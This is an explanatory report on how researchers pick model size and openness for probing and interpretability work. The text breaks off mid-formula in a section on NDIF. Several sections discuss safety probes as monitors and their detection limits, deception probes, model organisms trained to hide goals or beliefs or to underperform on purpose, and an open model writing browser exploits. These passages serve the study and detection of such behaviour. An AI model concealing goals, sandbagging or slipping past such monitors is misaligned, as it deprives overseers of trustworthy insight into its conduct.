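# Choosing model size and openness for probing and interpretability research

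## What a probe measures, and what size and openness mean

Interpretability research studies what an AI model has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Probing is one of its most common methods. A researcher runs texts through a language model, saves some of the intermediate numbers the model computes, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property of each text from those numbers. The property can be almost anything a person can label, such as the part of speech of a word, the truth of a sentence or the harm in a request. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to studies of word representations from 2015. Probing has since spread to AI safety. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) call probes a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time.

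A probe requires access to a model's internal numbers, so every probing study starts with the choice of a model. Candidates range from under one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to about a trillion, and developers differ widely in how much of a model they publish. Most researchers choose a mid-sized model (roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters) that they can download.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

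A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers: 28 of them in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 80 in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, transforms each token's list separately. Both parts add their output to the list that is already there. The running total for each token is the residual stream, an account that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

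h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the stream after layer l. The value of h for one token at one layer is an activation. Its length is the model's width, which is 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B. A text of 100 tokens therefore produces 2,800 activations in that model, or about ten million numbers, and a typical probe uses one activation out of the 2,800.

Researchers usually probe the activation at the last token. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text.

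### Training one probe

The truth experiment of Wu and Wei is a convenient example, because it uses the plainest kind of probe.

1. Collect labelled texts. Wu and Wei took short facts from a public database, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", and made a false twin of each by swapping the answer, here for "United States Marine Corps". False statements get the label 1 and true ones the label 0. Because the twins share all their other words, a probe cannot succeed by picking up on topic or length.
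2. Run the model on each text and save the activation h at one chosen layer, at the last token. The model itself stays unchanged throughout.
3. Fit p = sigmoid(w·h + b). Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a single extra number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1, so p works as the probability that the statement is false. Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the training texts, where y is the label, plus a penalty on large weights.
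4. Score the probe on texts it has never seen. Wu and Wei set aside 36,000 examples for each dataset.

If the width were two instead of 3,584, with h = (2, −1), w = (1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, then w·h + b = 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the probe gives about a 73% chance that the statement is false.

The weights w also define a direction in activation space, and the probe's score depends only on how far h lies along it. Researchers sometimes add such a direction back into the stream to change what the model does, and it is then called a steering vector. Wu and Wei's second design is a more elaborate probe that covers all layers at every token and needs 100,352 weights on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 3,584 for the simple one.

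### AUROC and probe error

Most recent work on safety probes reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

Suppose a probe gives three false statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three true statements the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs of one false and one true statement. The false statement scores higher in eight of them (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Probe error is 1 minus AUROC, here about 0.11. Wu and Wei prefer the error because AUROC cannot exceed 1, which makes late improvements look smaller than they are. For example, a rise in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the error.

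AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks positives above negatives. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe in the example classifies four of the six statements correctly. If all six scores were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but at the same threshold the probe would flag nothing and classify only three statements correctly. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare positives are. A probe that catches nine in ten harmful requests and flags one in a hundred harmless ones has a high AUROC, but if one request in 10,000 is harmful, it will raise about a hundred false alarms for every harmful request it catches.

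### The same probe at every layer

The procedure doesn't specify which layer to use. In layer-wise probing, the researcher saves the activations at every layer, trains a separate probe on each and compares the scores.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, did this on 60 models. They took 500 problems from each dataset and trained probes to predict how hard each problem was, one for every combination of layer and token position near the end of the prompt. They evaluated each probe with five-fold cross-validation, training on 80% of the problems, testing on the other 20%, and rotating until every problem had been in the test set. Difficulty is a graded label, so they scored the probes by rank correlation instead of AUROC. On coding problems, the best probe was at layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and at layer 42 in the 70B version.

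Both probes sit about halfway up their models, even though their layer numbers are far apart. The smaller model has 32 layers and the larger has 80. Studies that compare models therefore report relative depth. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), for example, divides each layer's index by the highest index in its model, which puts every model on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) found that probes on Llama-3.1 could identify a text's language and tense in early layers, while scores for more abstract properties, such as truth, peaked in the middle layers. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), probes predicted how many tokens a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model still had to write. Their error was high in the early layers, fell through the middle third and then levelled off. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*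 (2026) tested several sizes of three model families on a broad benchmark of text tasks. It found that the best depth was around 70% of the way through the model for Qwen3 and near 50% for Llama3 and Gemma3. In these results, the best depth seems to depend more on model family than on size.

The exact layer is often not critical. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) swept the layers of three models on a set of factual questions. From three-eighths of the depth upward, AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its maximum in the LLaMA and Qwen models and within 0.03 in Gemma. However, reporting the best of many noisy scores overstates a probe's performance. A model with 80 layers has more scores to choose from than a model with 32, which biases a comparison slightly towards the larger one. Picking the layer on one set of texts and reporting the score on another avoids this bias.

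### Decodable is not the same as used

If a probe separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.95, the property is decodable, meaning that the activations at that layer carry enough information for a linear classifier to tell the two apart. The model may not use that information. Belinkov points out that the probe and the model are trained separately, and that the probe's score can't be used to infer anything about the model's own predictions. He cites an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so knowing the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

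A high score may also come from the probe rather than the model. A linear classifier with 3,584 inputs can fit almost any labelling of 500 examples, even a random one, so its score on the training texts is not evidence about the model. Held-out texts help, but they tend to share words with the training texts, so a probe that has memorised words can still score well on them.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, using activations from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always have tag 17. Because the tags are random, a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

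| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the control task shows that the MLP probe could have reached its score largely by memorising, which is a good reason to start with linear probes. The control task also affects which layer looks better. A layer sweep that recorded only accuracy would have picked ELMo's first layer over its second (97.2 to 96.6), but the second layer was more selective (31.4 to 26.0).

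Belinkov notes that the design suits properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to extend it to whole sentences, where most safety-relevant properties lie. Later studies have adapted it to test for shortcuts in their own data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's chain of reasoning will work when the researchers patch it in elsewhere. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat their controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their scores.

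No control task can establish use, however. For that a researcher has to intervene in the model. Amnesic probing deletes the probe's direction from the activation,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

then lets the model carry on from h̃ and checks whether its behaviour gets worse. If it does, the model probably relied on something along that direction. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route. *Refit the Probe* (2026) has the same warning in its subtitle: removing a single direction is not a test of necessity.

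How much this matters depends on the purpose. A monitor that flags harmful requests can work on correlation alone. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept this if the correlation also holds on the data where the probe will run. They warn that activations have so many dimensions that a probe can easily pick up a spurious correlation, and they want probes tested on data that differ from the training set. Barez and colleagues allow probes for auditing and early triage, but they list judging a model's alignment or safety from probe results among the improper uses. They add that a low score does not show that a property is absent, because a linear probe may be too weak to find it.

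### What "size" refers to

A model's stated size is its parameter count, which depends on its width (the length of each activation) and its depth (the number of layers). Most parameters are in matrices whose two dimensions both grow with the width, so the count grows roughly with depth times width squared. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, while the 70B version has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. The larger model has about nine times as many parameters, but a linear probe on one of its layers has only twice as many weights, 8,192 instead of 4,096.

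That arithmetic holds for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in many of its layers with a set of alternatives, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It therefore has two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for any one token. For DeepSeek-V3, these are 671 billion and about 37 billion. Probing works the same way as in a dense model, since there is still one residual stream per token, but the researcher has to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory. It is unclear which number to use when comparing the model with a dense one. Wu and Wei avoided the problem by using only dense models.

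Models of the same size can also differ in training. A base model has only been pre-trained to predict the next token in a large body of text. A post-trained model has been trained further to follow instructions or to reason, and it takes input in a chat format with extra tokens around the user's words. Lugoloobi and Russell compared instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with variants trained further, mostly for coding. On coding problems, probe scores were 0.03 to 0.04 higher for some 7B variants and 0.05 to 0.06 lower for several 32B ones. These shifts are small, but if a study reports only "Qwen2.5-32B", readers can't tell which model it probed.

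The table lists some open-weight models in use or newly released in late 2026. For the families that Wu and Wei probed, it gives only the sizes they studied, and some of those families come in other sizes.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 0.8 to 9 billion | Wu and Wei |
| Ministral-3 | Mistral | 3 to 14 billion | Wu and Wei |
| OLMo-3 | Allen Institute for AI | 7 and 32 billion | Wu and Wei |
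| Gemma-4 | Google | up to 31 billion | Wu and Wei |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | 0.5 to 72 billion | Wu and Wei |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1 trillion | see below |

Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and is no longer a strong model, but it comes in seven sizes, which makes it useful for studying the effect of size. Mistral Large 4 is much newer and larger, with 1 trillion parameters. Mistral put its weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

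### Closed, open-weight and fully open

Outsiders can only send text to a closed model and receive text back, usually through a paid interface. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon among that month's releases and notes that nobody can download them. Openness can vary between models from the same company. TecAdmin's list also includes Qwen4-Max, although Alibaba publishes the weights of many other Qwen models. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open but not those of the more advanced Muse Wonder.

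Outsiders cannot train a probe on a closed model because they have no access to its hidden state h. They can only measure its behaviour, for example by comparing two closed models' answers over many prompts and having a third model summarise the differences, as Barez and colleagues describe. The developer's staff have access to h, and some publish probe results that nobody else can check.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, tokenizer and architecture anyone can download and run. With these, a researcher can do everything described above: save activations at any layer and token, train probes, delete directions, patch activations from one run into another, and steer the model. They can also train sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent an activation as a few active features out of many. Finally, they can train the model further, for instance to make a model organism,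 which is a model deliberately given a certain behaviour to test detection methods.

Researchers cannot tell from a model's weights alone what text it learned from, or when in training a property became decodable. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. OLMo-3 is the only such model family in the table. Researchers can train the same probe on successive checkpoints to see when its score starts to rise, and search the training data to check whether, and how often, the probe's test sentences appeared there. Sharkey and colleagues would also like a standard study model to have a repeatable training process and several copies trained from different random starting points, so that researchers can tell a general finding from an accident of one training run.

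## The case for mid-sized open-weight models

Researchers choose mid-sized open-weight models largely for practical reasons. Such a model runs on one or two GPUs, and other researchers can repeat the work on the same weights. It often already has tools and trained sparse autoencoders available, and it can usually be compared with smaller and larger models in the same family. By 2026 the better models of this size are also capable enough to show much of the behaviour that safety researchers want to study, such as concealing knowledge or deliberately underperforming.

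### Running and repeating an experiment

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) describe their hardware in unusual detail in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise "high-stakes" interactions, meaning those that could lead to significant harm. They computed the activations on a rented machine with two 80 GB Nvidia H100 GPUs. They could then train probes on the saved activations in two hours or less, using a single 40 GB A100. Storing 414 GB of datasets and activations cost under $10 a month. Computing for the whole project cost about $7,000, including failed experiments and the fine-tuning of several language models as rival classifiers.

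Llama-3.3-70B is at the top of the mid-sized range. Models up to Gemma-3-27B ran on a single H100. Fine-tuning a model takes more computing resources than reading its activations. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 12 billion parameters but left out the 27B and 70B models because of technical limitations. A researcher who plans to train model organisms therefore has more reason to choose a smaller model than one who only trains probes.

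Anyone can also rerun the work, which sometimes changes the result. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-implemented a well-known deception probe whose developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. They could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the alarm threshold from individual tokens pooled across all texts, although the probe scored whole responses. When they set the threshold correctly, the detection rate on the dataset they checked fell from 96% to 73.2%.

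### Which sparse autoencoders exist

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a long list of features that nobody specified beforehand. For an activation h it computes

f = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

where f is the list of features, σ is a function that sets most of them to zero, and ĥ is the activation rebuilt from the few that remain. Training adjusts the weights so that ĥ comes close to h while few features are active.

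SAEs are much larger than probes. A linear probe on one layer of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B needs 5,120 weights. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides SAEs for the same model, each with 81,920 features and about 840 million weights. SAEs for all 64 layers have about 54 billion weights, twice as many as the model itself. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used 14 data-centre GPUs to train SAEs on three Qwen3 models. The largest model has only 8 billion parameters, and they released SAEs for just its first nine layers. Most researchers who want to work with SAEs therefore pick a model that already has them.

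These are the main published suites for the three most popular families:

| Suite | Models | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 (Google) | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B, each as base and post-trained | Every layer: residual stream, attention output, MLP output |
| Qwen-Scope (Alibaba) | Qwen3: 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5: 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B | Every layer, residual stream only; base models, except that the 27B is post-trained |
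| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (Alibaba) | Post-trained Qwen3: 1.7B, 4B, 8B | Every layer at three sites; on the 8B, only the residual stream in nine layers |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Every layer and sublayer |

"A3B" in a model's name means that it is a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters. Google's original Gemma Scope, for the older Gemma 2 models, is still available.

The gaps in this coverage limit researchers' choice of models. Someone who wants to know how post-training changes a model's features will probably choose Gemma 3, because it has matching SAEs for the base and post-trained versions at every size. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) made the post-trained set by fine-tuning the base set on chat data, so the two are directly comparable. The only mixture-of-experts models in the table are two Qwen models, and the only Llama size is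 8B. The largest model in any of the four suites has 35 billion parameters in total, so work that relies on these suites is limited to the lower half of the mid-sized range or below it.

Research on circuits, the chains of features through which a model arrives at an output, tends to use even smaller models. It often relies on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. McDougall and colleagues trained ordinary transcoders for every size of Gemma 3, but cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. A cross-layer transcoder handles all the layers at once, and its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers.

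Published SAEs also lag behind the newest models. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation covers Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 but not Gemma 4, which is already in use. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* provides an SAE for each of the 64 layers of the more recent Qwen3.8-27B. Its developer trained them only on code, mainly to help build a small draft model, so they are a doubtful basis for studying topics such as deception in conversation.

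### Tools

The software is less tied to particular models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the tools available around Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features and the texts that activate them. InterpKit, still an early version in April 2026, works with any model on Hugging Face and can extract and apply a steering vector in a single command. SAELens is a library for training, loading and testing SAEs, and Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page explains how to use it to load Gemma Scope 2 in a few lines of code. The circuit-tracer library draws graphs of how features influence one another. Neuronpedia also offers graphs that include attention, but these are for Qwen3-1.7B.

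Support on Neuronpedia is uneven too. Visitors to its *Qwen Scope* page can browse the features of Qwen3.5-2B, but they can't enter new text to see which features it activates. A beginner may well choose a different model for that reason alone.

Lin and colleagues also feature a tool for replicating interpretability papers on other models, which runs on a MacBook. Zach Goldfine built it while learning the field and used it for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts. The replication covers six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

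The availability of published SAEs is a strong reason to prefer certain models for studies that use SAEs, but a weak one for plain probing, which doesn't need them. A researcher who only wants to train probes can choose almost any open-weight model that fits in memory.

### Comparing sizes within a family

A model family with several sizes makes it easy to check whether a result depends on the choice of model. For example, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether the short descriptions that language models write for SAE features still hold when a text changes language, script or wording. It focuses on Gemma-3-27B and Gemma Scope 2 in order to audit "the interpretability stack practitioners actually use". It also repeats the core analysis on Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B, where the main pattern holds, and on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope, where it broadly holds.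 All four models had published SAEs, so the extra checks required no new SAE training.

McKenzie and colleagues compared sizes to see how much a probe loses on a smaller model. They had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training texts, half of a roughly matched set of high- and low-stakes situations, and tested their probes on six quite different datasets, including medical notes, mental-health texts, tool-use conversations and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Since the stakes of a conversation often depend on many of its tokens, a probe on the last token alone did badly. They settled on an attention probe,

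p = sigmoid(Σₜ αₜ (v·hₜ)), with α = softmax(q·h₁, …, q·hₙ)

where hₜ is the activation at token t, and q and v are two learned lists of weights. The probe uses v to score each token and q to decide how much that token counts. The softmax function turns the values q·hₜ into positive shares that add up to 1.

The main probes read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. The team also trained attention probes on two smaller models, testing every fifth layer on the training data to find the best one. Averaged over the six datasets, AUROC was 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B. Measured as 1 − AUROC, probe error fell by about a quarter from 8B to 27B, and by only about 3% from 27B to 70B.

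This result is good news for anyone with a single GPU, but it covers only three models. Gemma-3-27B comes from a different family from the other two, so its score may reflect how Google trained it as much as its size, and a difference of 0.003 is too small to mean much. Measuring the effect of size properly takes many more models, as in Wu and Wei's work on probe error. There may also be ways to improve a probe that take fewer resources than moving to a larger model. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding just 32 labelled examples from the target dataset improved the 70B probes.

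They also compared the probes with prompting the same model to judge whether a text was high-stakes. Prompting scored 0.877 on the 8B model, slightly below the probe, and 0.929 on the 70B model, slightly above it. They suggest that probes may be especially useful on smaller models. That conclusion is shaky, because the same appendix also lists the two prompted models at 0.916 and 0.970 on the six test sets, which would put prompting ahead of the probes at both sizes. None of these probes is a finished monitor, even with an AUROC above 0.9. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best 70B probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier.

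### Is the model capable enough?

A mid-sized model is useful for studying a behavior only if it can produce that behavior. In its announcement of Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) mentions jailbreaks and gaps between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state as subjects to study with the new SAEs. Researchers can study such gaps only in a model that produces reasoning.

Progress in small models has weakened this objection. Cooney and colleagues list scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Llama-3.3-70B, released in late 2024, scores 14, while Qwen3.5-4B scores 27, Qwen3.5-27B scores 42 and Qwen3.6-27B scores 46. DeepSeek-V3.2, a mixture-of-experts model with more than twenty times as many parameters as the 27B models, also scores 42. Researchers can't tell from a benchmark average whether a model will show a particular behaviour,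 but they no longer have to use a weak model if they stay at 27B.

The default choice has changed as new models have come out. In September 2025, Qwen3 was a sensible starting point for a newcomer because its models could run with or without reasoning, came in a good range of sizes and were mostly dense. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 were decent options for work that didn't need reasoning, while Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss had a poorer reputation among interpretability researchers. Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 have come out since. For a beginner's first exercises, such as training a probe or making a steering vector, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, is enough.

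### The dispute over Llama 3.3 70B

One objection is that researchers keep using a model out of habit long after better ones have come out. They choose it because tools and earlier results already exist for it, and their work then produces more of both.

Llama 3.3 70B is the clearest case. Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms that researchers use to test lie detectors and audits. Five of the seven use Llama 3.3 70B, either alone or alongside other models. An organism is only a valid test of a lie detector if it believes one thing and says another. If it has learned to give a false answer without believing otherwise, it isn't lying, and the detector is right not to flag it. In most of the seven families, Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of such beliefs. They suspect this is partly because Llama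 3.3 70B is unreliable when asked about itself.

The evidence comes from three sets of yes/no questions. On the first, 22 questions about hidden goals and training, the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B wrongly answered yes to four. It answered yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" but no when asked if it had a "secret objective". On 11 questions about deliberate underperformance, it gave three false confessions, while Gemma 3 27B and both sizes of gpt-oss gave none. The third set had 40 questions on each of four hidden traits that other researchers had trained into model organisms. The ordinary Llama model has none of these traits, yet it claimed to have them in 31 of 160 answers. Qwen3.5-27B did so once and Qwen3.6-27B four times.

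The question lists are short, and an untrained model's false confession does not directly prove that a trained model lacks beliefs. Still, a gap of 31 to 1 is hard to attribute to chance, and it is a serious problem for any experiment that treats the model's reports about itself as true. It matters much less for probes that don't depend on the model's self-knowledge, such as the high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues and the standard deception probe that Cooney and colleagues tested on models told to lie in the prompt. The deception probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.84 on Llama 3.3 70B, the median for all the models they tested.

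The main argument for keeping an old default is that it makes results comparable. If one team tests a new detector on Llama and another tests a rival detector on Qwen, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the detectors or the models. A shared model removes that doubt and lets a newcomer test a method against several teams' work without rebuilding everything. For example, AuditBench, one of the five families, has 14 hidden behaviours in four versions each on Llama 3.3 70B. An audit of common practice, such as *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, needs to use the common model because common practice is what it examines.

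The link to earlier work is a good reason to include the old model in a study, but a poor reason to use it alone, especially if it may lack the property being studied. Cooney and colleagues kept that link by training their own versions of earlier organisms on Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. They used the designs of AuditBench and of Gender Secret, a family of organisms trained to hide a belief about the user's sex. They then gave old and new organisms the same indirect test, with tasks such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's sex. The new organisms acted on the hidden belief in 60% of cases on Qwen3.5 and 78% on Qwen3.6. An earlier organism, trained to believe that the user is male, did so in 49%.

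The proposed replacement for Llama is also a mid-sized open-weight model, so the objection applies to the habit of using Llama and doesn't weaken the case for mid-sized models. It may even strengthen that case, because a 27B model needs one GPU where Llama 3.3 70B needs two, and Qwen-Scope already has SAEs for every layer of the post-trained Qwen3.5-27B.

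## The case for the largest open-weight models

People worry most about what the strongest closed models will do, and much less about 27-billion-parameter models, which are convenient to study. Outsiders can't read the closed models' activations, so some researchers argue for studying the largest open-weight models as the nearest available substitute. A weaker model may not show the behaviour in question, or may produce it in a simpler way. The strength of this argument depends on how weak the usual study models are and how close the best open-weight models come to the closed ones.

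### Which models researchers have studied

The best-known evidence on the first point comes from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024), which took 184 papers from an earlier survey of interpretability research and looked up the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model in each. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gets 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%.

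Much better open-weight models had come out by then, so a shortage of good models can't be the whole explanation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering difficulty is a reason. A lab with high-end GPUs can study models of up to 70 billion parameters, but to study a larger one, researchers usually have to split it across several machines and make the experiment work on the split model.

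The figure is now out of date, although people still cite it. A 2026 conference abstract on the same tools, *NDIF*, uses the same 184 studies and reports a 40% gap on MMLU between commonly studied models and the frontier.

Researchers still use small and old models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) scores descriptions of SAE features on eight models: GPT-2, three models from the older Pythia family, and four Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. It uses two larger models, with 24 and 32 billion parameters, only to write and score the descriptions. A modified type of SAE made the top features easier to describe on GPT-2, all three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, but harder on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. On GPT-2 and Pythia alone, the change would have looked like a reliable improvement. Size doesn't explain the difference, since scores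 fell on one of the larger models tested and one of the smaller ones. Testing more model families exposed a problem that testing a single very large model might have missed.

The 2024 survey is a good argument against studying models that barely beat guessing. It is a much weaker argument against mid-sized models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues themselves name Yi-34B and Qwen 2 72B as possible parts of the solution, and object only that both scored below Llama 3.1 405B, then the strongest open-weight model. They also write that many capabilities appear only in the largest models. That was already in dispute, as one of the five papers they cite for it has the title *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

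### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The 8-point gap is about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

To calculate the four-month average lag, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that model, and counted the time since that date as the lag. The test is lenient, because an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of recalculations of the index on resampled benchmark scores. If it had to have the higher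 score outright, the average lag would be six months. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The real gap is probably larger than Epoch AI's estimate of four months. Epoch AI notes that closed labs don't always release their best models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied here, four months would become nearly eight. The same analysis says private benchmarks may overstate the gap for Chinese open models, because testers may rely on outside hosting companies whose copies may perform worse than the original. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, doubts that open models have come as close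 as a popular benchmark index suggests, and expects them to stay close only in coding.

Results for single skills suggest that open-weight models lag by over half a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September.

The best open-weight models can already do things that matter for safety. The top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Because the weights are public, a researcher with enough hardware can read the model's activations while it writes such an attack. At least for someone who studies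 dangerous capabilities, this is a better argument for large models than any benchmark average.

For other purposes, the benefit of size is less obvious. These are some scores from the data behind Epoch AI's May estimate:

| Model | Access | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | 159.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 151.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open-weight | 146.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (scored as Alibaba's hosted version, Qwen 3.5 Flash) | Open-weight | 144.9 |
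| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | Open-weight | 142.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 140.8 |

Kimi K2.6 scores 6.7 points higher than the mid-sized Qwen model and 7.8 points lower than GPT-5.5 Pro, so moving to the much larger open-weight model closes a little under half the gap to the closed frontier. DeepSeek-V3.2, also a very large model, scores only 1.6 points higher than the Qwen model. These comparisons are rough because each score has an uncertainty range of about ten points or more.

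The largest open-weight models have become much larger. NVIDIA's *Models*, a catalogue of models that run on the company's hardware, lists Kimi K3 at about 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion class, Mistral Large 4 at 1 trillion (52 billion active per token), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 552 billion (8 billion active per token). Published interpretability work includes tests of lie detectors on models of up to a trillion parameters, about a third the size of the newest Kimi models.

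### How a shared server works

Few researchers can run such models themselves. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project at Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation, keeps several large models running and lets many researchers experiment on the same copies for free. They write their experiments with NNsight, an open-source library that extends PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. An experiment goes through these steps:

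1. The researcher downloads an outline of the model from Hugging Face, without the weights, and writes ordinary PyTorch code that refers to its parts. In an example by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, three lines of code give Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the", set three neurons in one MLP to 10 at the last token, and mark the output for saving. With those neurons switched on, the model's continuation reverses its meaning, for instance from "truth" to "lie".
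2. NNsight doesn't run this code straight away. It turns the code into an intervention graph, which is a list of the operations and of the places where they connect to the model.
3. NNsight sends the graph as a small text file to a server that already holds the model. If the model is split across many GPUs, each part receives the whole graph.
4. The server runs the model on the prompt and carries out the researcher's operations at the right places.
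5. The server sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

The graph has a simple definition. Running a model is itself a graph C = (V, A, E), where V is the set of values (such as the residual stream after layer 10), A is the set of operations (such as layer 11) and E is the set of arrows between them. The experiment is a second, smaller graph C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two sets of arrows join them:

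getters G ⊆ V × A′

setters S ⊆ V′ × A

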